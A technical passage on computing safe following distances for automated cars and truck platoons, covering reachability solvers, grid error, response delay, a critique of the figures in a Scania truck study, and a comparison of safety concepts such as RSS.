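The solver works backwards from the final moment, lengthening the horizon by one time step each round. Once V stops changing, the points where V is zero form the boundary of the unsafe set.

The time step has to be short compared with the time the state takes to cross a grid cell, or the calculation becomes unstable. In *Computation of Avoidance Regions for Driver Assistance Systems*, Xausa, Baier and colleagues (2019) divide each variable's fastest rate of change by its grid spacing, add up the results, and keep the time step below half the inverse of that sum. A car-following grid might have 101 points per variable and cover gaps up to 100 m, relative speeds from −30 to 30 m/s and speeds up to 40 m/s. If neither car can accelerate faster than 6 m/s², their rule gives a time step of about 7 ms, so a five-second horizon takes about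 700 rounds.

Programs carry out the third step differently. Weekly and Bayen's program keeps the smaller of the old and new values of V after each full time step. hj_reachability, a widely used library from Stanford, replaces positive values of H with zero inside each of the three sub-steps of a time step. The two methods agree exactly for the simple procedure above, but only give nearly the same sets for the more accurate procedure that both programs use. In a standard aircraft-pursuit game, the two programs differed by four cells out of about 11,200.

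The hand solution can be used to test other parts of a car-following solver besides the 18.75 m boundary of the running example. With the automated car at 30 m/s, the lead car at 28 m/s and the braking limits swapped, the boundary should be at 1.0 m. This tests whether the solver finds the closest approach while both cars are still moving. The test needs a grid spacing finer than 1 m, because at that spacing an error of one cell is as large as the answer. If the lead car is pulling away and has the weaker brakes, V should equal the current gap, which tests the "min with zero". A discrepancy that shrinks as the grid gets finer is probably grid error, but one that stays the same probably means the equation or the code is wrong.

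### The cost of more variables

A grid with 101 points per variable has about 1.03 million points for three variables, 104 million for four and 10.5 billion for five, so each new variable multiplies the work by about a hundred. Car following needs five variables if both cars have limited jerk. Storing one four-byte number per point would then take 42 GB, more than twice the memory of the graphics card that Weekly and Bayen used. The PATH proof needs no grid for its four-variable game because it follows a single drive from each state.

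Finer grids also take more computation. Halving the spacing in three variables gives eight times as many points and twice as many time steps, so about 16 times the work.

Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors (GPUs), which can update many grid points at once. The table gives the time for one complete solution in 32-bit arithmetic. The desktop card was an Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada, and the embedded computer was a Jetson AGX Thor, the kind of computer that could go in a robot or a car.

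| Game | Points per variable | Weekly and Bayen, desktop | hj_reachability, desktop | Weekly and Bayen, embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pursuit, three variables | 51 | 8.9 ms | 52 ms | 29 ms |
| Aircraft pursuit, three variables | 101 | 102 ms | 804 ms | 355 ms |
| Two-vehicle pursuit, four variables | 31 | 16 ms | 150 ms | 54 ms |
| Two-vehicle pursuit, four variables | 51 | 222 ms | 3,885 ms | not given |

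The new solver finishes the whole calculation on the smallest grid in the table, which has about 133,000 points, in under 9 ms. In 2000, a single iteration on a smaller grid took Tomlin and colleagues over an hour. Faster hardware does not change how steeply computing time grows as the grid gets finer. With four variables, going from 31 to 51 points per variable should take about 12 times as long, and it took 13.5 times as long. Weekly and Bayen say that above four variables, people will still need to split the problem into smaller ones or use neural approximations.

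These times are for other games, and the aircraft game has a horizon of only two seconds. A five-second car-following game would need a different number of time steps, but it has three variables and should take a similar order of magnitude of time to compute. For the basic game, the closed-form answer is even faster and has no grid error. A grid is useful when the failure criterion permits light contact, or when an existing controller's responses are too complicated to analyse by hand.

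Some methods avoid the grid. Bansal and colleagues describe one, based on the Hopf-Lax formula, that calculates the value at a single state in real time if the equations of motion are linear. The car-following equations are linear while both cars move, but not once a car stops, because its speed cannot fall below zero. The running example depends on this limit, because the lead car stops 1.25 s before the automated car.

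### What grid error does to the guarantee

As the grid gets finer, the numerical solution approaches the true value function. On any finite grid, however, the computed boundary can lie on either side of the true one. If the computed boundary in the running example is 18.5 m, a car at 18.6 m appears safe when it isn't.

Xausa and colleagues measured how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer, in a problem where a car must steer around an obstacle. The problem has no opponent and four variables: two for position, one for direction and one for speed. They started with 70 × 8 grid points for position and doubled both numbers three times. The largest error in V fell from 0.489 to 0.006, while the computing time rose from 0.34 s to 69.4 s.

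These errors are differences from the same solver's result on an even finer grid, not from an exact solution. Every grid had 20 points for direction and only six for speed, which ranged from 5 to 65 m/s, so the comparison can't measure errors caused by the coarse speed grid. Those errors could be large for a following car, because stopping distance depends on the square of speed. As a separate check, Xausa and colleagues solved the problem with a different method and found good agreement, though they expected it only to within about one grid cell, or 1 m.

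How a program handles the edges of the grid can affect the computed set even more than grid spacing does. In the four-variable pursuit game, the unsafe set that Weekly and Bayen computed was at first 7.1–7.5% smaller than the one from hj_reachability. Most of the difference came from how the programs estimated values beyond the edge of the grid, and the rest came from how much artificial smoothing they applied. When both settings matched, the difference was at most 0.6%.

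A car-following grid has the same problem, because its unsafe set also reaches the edge. In the running example, an automated car at 40 m/s behind a lead car at 10 m/s needs a gap of about 127 m, which a grid that stops at 100 m does not cover. The simplest fix is to extend the grid well past every state in which the controller will use the result.

Reducing arithmetic precision from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers left the unsafe set unchanged in Weekly and Bayen's two- and three-variable games, and changed at most 0.1% of cells in the four-variable games. Weekly and Bayen still recommend treating a thin band along the set's boundary as uncertain.

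A designer can allow for numerical error with a safety margin. If the computed V is never wrong by more than 0.5 m, counting only states with V above 0.5 m as safe restores the guarantee but increases the required gap from 18.75 m to 19.25 m. The designer has to know that the error stays within 0.5 m, and a convergence test can support this but not prove it.

*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) calculates upper and lower bounds on the value function instead of a single estimate. For car following, a cell would be safe if its lower bound is above zero and unsafe if its upper bound is below zero. The method refines only unclassified cells, which avoids unnecessary computation far from the boundary between safe and unsafe states. It covers deterministic systems in discrete time, so applying it to this game would require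 adding an opponent and accounting for what happens between time steps.

Checking for collisions only at discrete times introduces its own error. Xausa and colleagues show that between two checks, the distance can fall below the smaller of the two measured distances by at most half the time step times the greatest relative speed. With checks every 10 ms and a closing speed of 30 m/s, a 15 cm margin is enough to cover this error.

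### Neural approximations

A neural network can represent V without a grid. DeepReach, a method Bansal and Tomlin published in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. The memory required need not grow exponentially with the number of variables, which makes the method attractive for games with several cars. Weekly and Bayen note that such a network is quick to use but harder to certify than a grid solution.

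Training reduces the residual, the difference between the two sides of the equation. A small average residual doesn't support a guarantee, because the network may be badly wrong in a small region that training rarely sampled. In car following, that region could be the narrow band of states where the automated car should start to brake.

Several follow-ups to DeepReach use probabilistic methods to correct the computed set, so they show only that the corrected set is probably right. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead proves a bound on the residual everywhere in the region of interest. It uses this bound to derive one set that is guaranteed to contain the true unsafe set and another that is guaranteed to lie inside it.

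The limit on the residual determines the safety margin. If the residual never exceeds ε and the network is exact at τ = 0, V is wrong by at most ε·τ. In the running example, a residual of at most 0.1 m/s over five seconds gives an error of at most 0.5 m, so the automated car would again need a gap of 19.25 m. If the limit were 1 m/s, the car would need 23.75 m.

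## Allowing for delay and unequal brakes

The 18.75 m gap in the running example is based on both cars braking at the same instant. In practice, the automated car must first detect that the car ahead is slowing, decide to brake and build up pressure in its brakes. The response delay is the time from when the lead car starts to slow until the automated car's brakes take effect.

### What half a second costs

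Suppose the automated car holds its speed during the delay. At 30 m/s it travels 15 m in half a second, then needs 75 m to stop, as before. The lead car still stops in 56.25 m. If ρ is the response delay, the safe gap is

vρ + v²/(2b_A) − v_L²/(2b_L) = 15 + 75 − 56.25 = 33.75 m

Half a second of delay adds 80% to the gap, and each further tenth of a second adds 3 m. If the cars travel at the same speed and have equal brakes, their stopping distances cancel and the required gap is vρ, the speed times the delay. The required time headway therefore equals the delay at any speed.

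During the half-second delay, the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and slows by 4 m/s, which uses up only 1 m of the extra 15 m. The other 14 m is used up after the automated car starts braking, because the delay has left it closing on the lead car at 4 m/s.

A designer can use this to account for delay in a safe set that a solver computed without it. The designer takes 1 m off the gap and 4 m/s off the relative speed, then checks the new state against the set. With the automated car at 30 m/s and the lead car at 26 m/s, the formula without delay requires 32.75 m at the adjusted relative speed, and adding back the 1 m gives 33.75 m again. A designer who adjusts the gap but forgets the relative speed gets 19.75 m, which is 14 m too short.

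The calculation assumes that the automated car holds its speed during the delay. If the car is instead accelerating at 2 m/s² when the lead car brakes, it keeps accelerating until its own brakes take effect. It then covers 15.25 m during the delay, reaches 31 m/s and needs about 80.1 m to stop, so the safe gap rises to 39.1 m. The designer can accept the longer gap or prevent the car from accelerating near the boundary.

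### Which car has the better brakes

Swapping the two cars' brakes changes the safe gap far more than the delay does. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 6 m/s², with both starting at 30 m/s and the same half-second delay, the safe gap is 3 m, compared with 33.75 m when the weaker brakes are behind. During the delay, the lead car slows to 27 m/s and the gap shrinks by 0.75 m. The automated car then takes another 1.5 s to match the lead car's speed, and the gap shrinks by a further 2.25 m. The formula above does not include this shrinkage and gives −3.75 m, which wrongly suggests that any gap is safe.

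When two cars start at equal speeds and the follower has the better brakes, delay makes them come closest in the middle of a stop, which never happens without delay. The designer therefore needs the closest-approach case of the hand solution as well as the stopping distances.

Braking capacity also changes with load. If two trucks have the same brakes and one weighs 25% more, the heavier one slows only 80% as hard.

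### The Scania truck study

Trucks that follow each other closely meet less air resistance and burn less fuel, which gives their operators a reason to keep gaps short. Alam (2014), in *Fuel-Efficient Heavy-Duty Vehicle Platooning*, computed safe sets for two Scania trucks and then tested real trucks at a site near Stockholm.

The game is the usual one, and its state consists of the lead truck's speed, the gap and the closing speed. Unlike the car-following equations used so far, the model includes rolling resistance and air drag, and the drag on the following truck depends on the gap. The road is flat and the trucks cannot reverse. Alam solved the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation on a grid with Ian Mitchell's level-set toolbox.

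Both trucks weigh 40 tonnes, the legal maximum for long-haul trucks in most European countries, and can brake at up to 3 m/s². Their top speed is 90 km/h, or 25 m/s. The horizon is 8.33 s, the time a truck needs to stop from that speed.

Alam reports three minimum gaps for trucks travelling at the same speed:

- 1.2 m for identical trucks with no delay
- 13 m with no delay if the lead truck has the stronger brakes
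- 2 m for identical trucks with a delay of 500 ms

With equal brakes and no delay, the hand solution allows any gap above zero. The 1.2 m comes from air drag, which slows the lead truck slightly more than the truck behind it. This effect grows with speed, so the boundary is at 0.2 m for speeds up to 2.5 m/s and at 1.1 m at 25 m/s.

### Checking the truck figures

The 2 m figure is hard to reconcile with the hand calculation. At 25 m/s, a truck travels 12.5 m during a half-second delay, so trucks with equal brakes need a gap of at least 12.5 m, however hard they brake. At that speed, a 2 m gap is enough for a delay of at most 0.08 s.

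Alam describes the correct method, which is to shift the set along both the gap axis and the relative-speed axis. The thesis gives the shifts as 0.8 m and 3.25 m/s. But the final figure of 2 m is the sum of 1.2 m and 0.8 m, so it seems to leave out the relative-speed shift. In the thesis's table of test states, a closing speed of 3.6 m/s is paired with a gap of 13.7 m, even at a truck speed of only 10.4 m/s. Including the 3.25 m/s shift should therefore have added about 12 m.

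The shifts don't match the stated brakes either. A truck braking at 3 m/s² loses 1.5 m/s in half a second, not 3.25 m/s. An earlier thesis, *Fuel-Efficient Distributed Control for Heavy Duty Vehicle Platooning* (Alam, 2011), probably explains the mismatch. It reports the same three gaps and the same table, but with braking of up to 6.5 m/s² and a horizon of 4 s. Half a second of braking at 6.5 m/s² gives the shifts of 3.25 m/s and 0.8 m.

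The 13 m figure also fits the earlier braking limit. In the 2011 thesis it applies to a following truck 10 tonnes heavier than the lead truck. With the same brake force, the heavier truck slows at about 5.2 m/s² instead of 6.5 m/s², and the difference in stopping distances from 25 m/s is about 12 m. If the lead truck braked at 3 m/s², the heavier truck would slow at only 2.4 m/s² and the difference would be 26 m. The later thesis seems to have changed the stated braking limit and horizon but kept numbers from the older calculation. With the later, weaker brakes, a 13 m gap would be half of what such a pair of trucks needs.

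A 2 m gap is still not enough, because the delay alone requires 12.5 m at either braking limit. The 500 ms delay is also somewhat short, because it covers only transmission and detection. Alam's 2011 thesis counts actuation, the time the brakes take to respond, as a third part of the delay. At 25 m/s, each tenth of a second of actuation would add another 2.5 m.

Alam simulated two trucks in a much more detailed model, with 626 state variables per truck, from starting states that appear to lie on or close to the computed boundary. This section compares four of those states with the stopping-distance formula, ignoring drag and delay.

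| Following truck's speed | Closing speed | Alam's starting gap | Formula, 3 m/s² | Formula, 6.5 m/s² | Closing speed × 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.1 m/s | 18.3 m/s | 71.9 m | 97.3 m | 44.9 m | 73.2 m |
| 20.2 m/s | 11.7 m/s | 45.7 m | 56.0 m | 25.8 m | 46.8 m |
| 10.4 m/s | 3.6 m/s | 13.7 m | 10.3 m | 4.8 m | 14.4 m |
| 25.1 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 2.3 m | 4.1 m | 1.9 m | 2.0 m |

In the first three rows, the starting gap is close to the closing speed multiplied by four seconds, but not to either braking limit. A solver would produce this pattern over a 4 s horizon if it let the trucks keep braking past standstill, because equal brakes would then keep the closing speed constant throughout. But Alam describes a constraint that stops the lead truck from reversing, so the cause remains uncertain. In these three simulations the trucks stopped between 6.7 m and 10.9 m apart, and Alam attributes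 the spare distance to the simple model being less accurate at low speeds.

At 6.5 m/s², every gap in the table is longer than safety requires. At 3 m/s², three of the four are too short, the first by 25 m.

A gap of about 2 m can work only if the lead truck cooperates. If it announces by radio that it is about to brake and waits for the message to arrive before braking, both trucks brake together and the effective delay almost vanishes. But this changes the game, since a lead truck that waits for its follower is no longer an opponent. In *Provably Safe Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons*, Sadraddini, Sivaranjani and colleagues (2017) make the related criticism that treating a platoon's leader as an adversary may be too conservative, because it ignores any intelligent control over that vehicle.

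### The track tests

For the later tests, Alam used a lead truck of 25 tonnes and a following truck of 23.6 tonnes, both much lighter than the 40-tonne trucks in the model. They exchanged data over IEEE 802.11p, a wireless standard for vehicles. An automatic procedure brought them to a chosen speed and gap and then ordered both to brake at 3 m/s². The tests covered three scenarios, and Alam plots one run of each:

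- Both trucks travelled at 70 km/h, 30 m apart. They stopped about 37 m apart.
- The following truck approached at 60 km/h while the lead truck was doing 20 km/h. Braking began at a gap of 65 m and ended at 23 m.
- The lead truck accelerated away and then braked. The gap was 76 m at the start and 87 m at the end.

The 60 km/h run agrees well with the hand solution. Braking at 3 m/s² from those speeds should use up about 41 m of gap, and the trucks used 42 m.

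The equal-speed run is less reassuring than it looks, because the gap grew by 7 m even though the engineers had calibrated the brakes to make the trucks behave alike. A stop from 70 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about 63 m, so the following truck must have stopped in about 10% less distance than the lead truck. If the trucks had swapped places, the gap would presumably have shrunk by about 7 m, several times the 1.2 m that the computed set allows for identical trucks.

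Braking force also varies from one stop to the next. In earlier tests with two lighter vehicles, Alam found that the newer one braked harder on a second run than on the first for the same braking request. Alam, Besselink and colleagues (2015) explain in *Heavy-Duty Vehicle Platooning for Sustainable Freight Transportation* that a modern truck spreads braking over several systems so that none overheats. The force it achieves therefore depends on the state of those systems at the time.

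In some of the later runs, the lead truck briefly braked at 4.8 m/s², above the 3 m/s² limit in the stated model. Some trajectories that began with the following truck going faster than the lead truck entered the computed unsafe set and then left it. Alam points out that they would not have crossed a boundary computed for 4.8 m/s², and that no collision occurred. However, the safety guarantee no longer applied, because the lead truck had exceeded the model's braking limit. If a lead truck kept braking at 4.8 m/s² and the one behind could brake at only 3 m/s², the safe gap at 25 m/s would be 39 m even with no delay.

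The trucks never drove at the gaps computed from the set. For safety, Alam started the braking at gaps of about 30 m or more, then shifted each recorded trajectory to begin on the computed boundary. This is a reasonable way to measure how much the gap shrinks during a stop. Both trucks followed a fixed braking command that did not depend on the distance between them, so the gap should shrink by about the same amount whether it starts at 2 m or 30 m.

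Shifted trajectories can't show whether the radar works at 2 m or whether the controller would detect the boundary in time. They also leave out the effect of close following on air drag, which slows the truck behind slightly less at short gaps.

The experiments hardly tested the response delay. The lead truck's braking command went first to its radio unit, which broadcast it and passed it back to the truck's own brakes, so both trucks began braking almost together. Delays of 200–300 ms occurred occasionally, and Alam adjusted the starting gaps to allow for them. Testing the 500 ms claim would require the lead truck to brake without warning and the following truck to detect the braking itself.

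Alam also ran tests with deliberately unequal brakes. When the following truck's brakes were 30–40% weaker, the gap shrank throughout the stop, and most of the shifted trajectories ended with a few metres to spare. When they were 20–30% stronger, the gap stayed the same or grew. Alam concludes that platoons should put the trucks with the strongest brakes at the back, and that gaps of a few decimetres would then have been enough for the system on the track. The advice on ordering is sound, but such short gaps depend on the trucks starting to brake at the same time. With a delay of 500 ms, a truck that brakes at 3.75 m/s² behind one that brakes at 3 m/s² needs a gap of about 1.9 m at 25 m/s.

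On public roads the gaps were much longer. In the fuel-saving trials of Alam and colleagues, three trucks drove at 75 km/h with a time gap of one second, or about 21 m, because Swedish law did not allow a shorter one. With equal brakes, that gap allows for one second of delay.

### Measurement error, grip and slope

A designer can allow for other uncertainties the same way as for unequal brakes, by widening the bounds. The designer assumes the lead car has the best braking that conditions could give it and the automated car has the worst.

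Turri, Besselink and Johansson (2017), in *Cooperative Look-Ahead Control for Fuel-Efficient and Safe Heavy-Duty Vehicle Platooning*, do this for trucks on hilly roads. In their model, a truck's strongest deceleration is the sum of four terms:

- the braking force the road can support, which depends on the friction coefficient and the efficiency of the brakes
- the pull of gravity along the slope, which helps uphill and hurts downhill
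- rolling resistance
- air drag

They find the largest and smallest values of this sum over a limited range of speeds and slopes. They use the largest to calculate the stopping distance of the truck ahead and the smallest to calculate that of the truck behind. This gives the familiar difference in stopping distances, together with the condition that the trucks do not overlap.

To prove that the resulting set is safe, Turri and colleagues check its boundary. There, if the following truck brakes at its worst-case limit, the margin in the stopping-distance condition cannot shrink, whatever the truck ahead does within its own limits, so the state never leaves the set. The proof relies on the following truck's worst-case braking being no stronger than the best-case braking of the truck ahead. Identical trucks always meet this condition, but a mixed platoon with strong brakes at the back would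 need the closest-approach case again.

Slope matters most when brakes are weak. A 3% slope, the steepest on the road in the fuel trials, adds or removes about 0.29 m/s² of deceleration. If two identical trucks are travelling at 25 m/s and each can be on a different slope of up to 3%, they need a gap of 4.4 m with nominal braking of 6.5 m/s² and 20.6 m with nominal braking of 3 m/s², before allowing for any delay.

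The next table gives the effect of several allowances on the running example, all with the half-second delay.

| Allowance | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 33.75 m |
| Gap wrong by up to 0.5 m, each car's speed by up to 0.5 m/s | 38.9 m |
| Slopes of up to 3%, the worst one for each car | 39.6 m |
| Automated car can brake at only 4 m/s², lead car still at 8 m/s² | 71.25 m |

Errors in speed increase the required gap more than errors in distance. An error of half a metre in the measured gap adds half a metre, but underestimating the automated car's own speed by 0.5 m/s adds nearly 2.8 m, because the car travels further both during the delay and while stopping. Old measurements count as extra delay. The Scania trucks' radar sent a new distance every 40 ms, but the control unit took a reading only every 100 ms. At 30 m/s, a measurement that is a tenth of a second old adds 3 m to the required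 gap.

The slope figure of 39.6 m is probably too cautious for two cars on the same hill. If both are going down a 3% slope, the gap is about 35.5 m. The full 39.6 m applies when the automated car is going downhill and the lead car uphill for the whole stop, as in a dip.

Poor grip is dangerous mainly when it affects the cars differently. If the whole road is slippery and neither car can brake harder than 4 m/s², the safe gap is only the 15 m needed to allow for the delay. If only the automated car is on the slippery stretch, the safe gap is 71.25 m. Turri and colleagues vary speed, slope and air drag when they compute their bounds, but treat the friction coefficient as known. A designer who doesn't know the grip under each vehicle would have to widen the bounds further.

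The safety condition accounts for communication delay by comparing where each truck will be one time step from now with where the truck ahead was one step ago, since a radio message may be that old. In a simulation of three identical trucks on a flat road, the lead truck braked at 7 m/s² for one second and later braked at the same rate to a full stop. The trucks behind had no advance warning, and none collided.

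## Choosing what the car ahead may do

The running example lets the lead car brake at up to 8 m/s², and every safe gap computed from it depends on that limit. The designer has to choose the limit and decide whether it represents how hard the lead car can brake or how hard its driver may reasonably brake. The arithmetic is the same either way, but the choice affects who is to blame when a lead car brakes harder than the limit.

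### Five assumptions, one game

Companies and researchers have proposed several rules for deciding when a traffic situation is safe. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) calls these rules safety concepts and translates them into versions of the same differential game. The versions differ in whether each car seeks or avoids a collision and in which manoeuvres it may use.

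The strictest concept uses forward reachable sets. A car's forward reachable set contains every place it could be at a given future moment, and a state is unsafe if the two cars' sets ever overlap. In the game, this means both cars act to cause a collision, so the maximum over the automated car's acceleration becomes a minimum. If the automated car in the running example can accelerate at 2 m/s², the worst case is that it speeds up while the lead car brakes. The required gap is then 45 m for a three-second horizon and almost 119 m for five seconds, and it keeps growing with the horizon. This check is useless for car following because it assumes the automated car won't brake to avoid a collision.

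Next comes the worst-case game from the earlier sections, in which only the lead car seeks a collision.

Nvidia's Safety Force Field gives each road user a safety procedure. For a car in a lane, the procedure is to brake at least as hard as a set schedule requires until it stops. A second schedule describes the hardest braking possible. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (2019), Nistér, Lee and colleagues call the region of space and time the car could occupy between these two schedules its claimed set. The following car must start its safety procedure before its claimed set touches the lead car's. In Leung and colleagues' reformulation, both cars seek a collision but may use only their safety procedures. The automated car therefore brakes as gently as its schedule allows, here 6 m/s², and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s².

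In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, each car brakes at a prescribed rate, and a state is unsafe if the cars would then collide. Because each car has only one possible manoeuvre, the game has no choices to minimise or maximise over.

The last concept assumes that both cars keep their present speed. In a variant that Leung and colleagues class as contingency safety, the automated car may brake while the lead car keeps its speed.

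The table compares the gaps these concepts require when the automated car is travelling at 30 m/s and there is no delay. The two concepts that need a time limit use five seconds.

| Safety concept | Lead car at 30 m/s | Lead car at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Forward reachable sets | 118.75 m | 168.75 m |
| Worst-case game | 18.75 m | 68.75 m |
| Safety Force Field | 18.75 m | 68.75 m |
| RSS | 18.75 m | 68.75 m |
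| Lead car keeps its speed, automated car brakes | any gap above zero | 33.3 m |
| Both keep their speed | any gap above zero | 100 m |

The constant-speed assumption requires the least room when the cars travel at the same speed. When the lead car is much slower, it requires more room than the worst-case game because it leaves out the automated car's brakes.

The worst-case game, the Safety Force Field and RSS give the same answers because full braking is each car's best play in a single lane, so removing its other options doesn't change the result. In the worst-case game, the lead car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the automated car at up to 6 m/s². In RSS, 8 m/s² is instead the hardest braking the lead car may reasonably use, and 6 m/s² is the least braking the automated car commits to.

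### The RSS formula

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the minimum safe gap as

d_min = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_A) − v_L²/(2b_L))

where:

- v is the speed of the automated car and v_L the speed of the lead car
- ρ is the response time, called the response delay in the running example
- a is the automated car's greatest acceleration during that time
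- b_A is the least braking the automated car will apply afterwards
- b_L is the greatest braking it expects from the lead car

This is the earlier formula for a delayed response, with acceleration during the delay included. In the running example, an acceleration of 2 m/s² again gives 39.1 m.

The choice of b_A matters as much as the choice of b_L. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, treats b_A as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so that passengers don't go through an emergency stop whenever the car responds. Hasuo quotes one published set of values, with a response time of 0.3 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², comfortable braking (b_A) of 4 m/s² and lead-car braking (b_L) of 8 m/s². At 30 m/s, the required gap with these values is 69.9 m. Raising b_A to 6 m/s² would reduce it to 30.9 m.

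RSS turns the formula into a driving rule. A situation is dangerous once the gap is shorter than d_min. For the next ρ seconds, the automated car may drive in any way that keeps its acceleration at or below a. It must then brake at b_A or harder until the gap is safe again. By the definition of d_min, the cars can't collide during this response. The response ends when the gap is safe or the automated car has stopped, and a stopped car may not move again until the gap is safe. Every drive therefore consists of safe periods and responses without collisions, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the rule safe by induction over these periods.

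The proof of the formula requires b_A to be smaller than b_L. Otherwise the cars can be closest partway through the stop, the case that Koopman and colleagues found missing. A designer can meet this condition by committing the car to brake less hard than it is able to. If the automated car can brake at 8 m/s² and the lead car at 6 m/s², with no acceleration during the half-second delay, then the formula is valid with b_A set just below 6 m/s² and gives a gap of 15 m. A full analysis using the real braking limits gives 3 m.

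The formula also applies only if the lead car doesn't move backwards. If the lead car rolls back down a hill into the car behind, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider that lead car responsible.

### Who is to blame

Suppose the lead car brakes at 9 m/s² while the automated car is 39.1 m behind it and accelerating at 2 m/s². The automated car needs a gap of 45.3 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the lead car at about 8.7 m/s even though it responds exactly as RSS requires.

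Under RSS, the lead driver is responsible for this crash. The rules bind both cars, and the lead car must not brake harder than b_L while the gap is unsafe. Nistér and colleagues divide the duties similarly. The following car is solely responsible for the gap, and the lead car keeps its right to brake, but only up to the maximum schedule.

RSS adds a duty that may put some of the blame back on the automated car. If another car breaks the rules, the automated car must avoid the crash if it can do so without causing a different one. An automated car that could have braked harder than b_A, or steered into an empty lane, would have had to try.

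These proposals about responsibility may not match traffic law. Breşug (2021), in *Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles with Safety Guarantees*, quotes the German rule that a driver must keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead suddenly slows down or stops. The driver in front probably doesn't know about b_L, and the rule sets no limit on how sudden the braking can be, so nothing in its wording shifts the blame to that driver when braking reaches 8 m/s².

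Hasuo sees a clear division of responsibility as a major benefit of RSS, because manufacturers currently face liabilities they can't estimate. But RSS also gives manufacturers an incentive to choose a low b_L, because their cars can then follow more closely and more of the resulting crashes count as someone else's fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that regulation should set the values, which would remove this conflict of interest.

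### Where the numbers come from

The standard IEEE 2846-2022 sets out which kinds of assumption a safety model for automated driving should make about other road users, but it does not specify the numerical values.

UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, as adopted in 2020, requires the system to avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in if the time to collision is longer than v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v_rel is the difference in speed. An automated car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 s can just meet this limit. At a speed difference of 20 m/s, the system must avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 40 m. The requirement applies only if the other car keeps its speed, so it sets no bound on how hard a lead car may brake.

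Published vehicle data suggest that 8 m/s² is too low to be a physical limit on braking. Mair and Althoff (2023), in *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning*, use braking limits of 9 and 10 m/s² for two cars and 5 to 6 m/s² for three trucks. For an unknown vehicle they assume 12 m/s². Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can. Owners can fit better brakes and grippier tyres, the friction coefficient between some materials exceeds 1, and the strength of the driver's leg can also affect braking.

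The next table varies the lead car's braking in the running example, with the half-second delay. The automated car brakes at 6 m/s² throughout.

| Assumed lead braking | Gap if the automated car holds its speed during the delay | Gap if it accelerates at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15 m | 20.3 m |
| 7 m/s² | 25.7 m | 31.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 33.75 m | 39.1 m |
| 9 m/s² | 40 m | 45.3 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 50.3 m |
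| 12 m/s² | 52.5 m | 57.8 m |
| Stops instantly | 90 m | 95.3 m |

Each increase in the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead adds less to the required gap than the one before: going from 6 to 7 m/s² adds 10.7 m, while going from 9 to 10 m/s² adds only 5 m. A designer who has already accepted 8 m/s² can cover nearly all ordinary cars by adding about 11 m.

Underestimating how hard the lead car can brake can cause a serious collision. If the designer assumes 8 m/s² and the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 11.25 m too short, and the automated car hits the stationary lead car at 11.6 m/s, or 42 km/h. The impact speed is this high because a braking car loses more speed per metre as it slows, so much of its speed remains to be lost in the last few metres.

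In the last row of the table, b_L is unlimited, which means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this extreme case and say it doesn't allow a normal flow of traffic. At 30 m/s it requires a headway of about 3.2 s, compared with 1.3 s for the 39.1 m gap. Some drivers leave three seconds on an empty road, but in dense traffic other cars would keep moving into the space.

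### When the assumption fails

A lead car that runs into a stationary queue can stop in a few metres. Hasuo excludes such events with a "no comet" assumption, on the grounds that the car behind isn't responsible for hitting a lead car stopped dead by a comet. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a boulder that falls onto the road. Pile-ups, unlike comets and boulders, are not rare, and they endanger the passengers whoever is responsible. If the lead car stops instantly when the automated car is 33.75 m behind at a steady 30 m/s, the automated car has 18.75 m left when its brakes take effect and hits the lead car at 26 m/s.

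Allowing for a partial loss of speed, such as the sudden 3 m/s drop in Tomlin and colleagues' model, requires a smaller gap than the full 90 m. In the running example, the lead car would then brake from 27 m/s, and the safe gap would rise from 33.75 m to 44.4 m.

After a cut-in, the gap can be unsafe as soon as the new lead car arrives. Suppose a car at 30 m/s moves in 15 m ahead of the automated car. If the new lead car brakes at 8 m/s² straight away, the automated car hits it with a closing speed of about 8.5 m/s. RSS has a rule against reckless cut-ins. Cars travelling side by side are already too close lengthways, so the danger comes from the sideways movement, and the car making it has to stop moving over.

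Mair and Althoff assume that a car which has just cut in won't brake harder than 1 m/s² for the next four seconds. The automated car has those four seconds to restore a safe gap. In the example, braking at about 1.5 m/s² from the moment of the cut-in is enough, even if the new lead car brakes at 1 m/s² throughout. If the new lead car brakes harder, the automated car drops the assumption at once and makes an emergency stop if necessary. The assumption lets the automated car avoid a violent stop after every cut-in, but for up to four seconds it isn't guaranteed to avoid a collision if the other driver cuts in and then brakes hard.

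The lead car can also swerve out of the lane and reveal a slower or stationary vehicle. A gap that was safe behind the first car may be far too short for the second. Breşug's controller therefore considers every relevant vehicle ahead, including those in the next lane that may cut in. Mair and Althoff do the same for vehicles outside a platoon and also require the car to be able to stop within its sensor range, which is 200 m in their simulations. These checks work only if the sensors can detect vehicles beyond the lead car.

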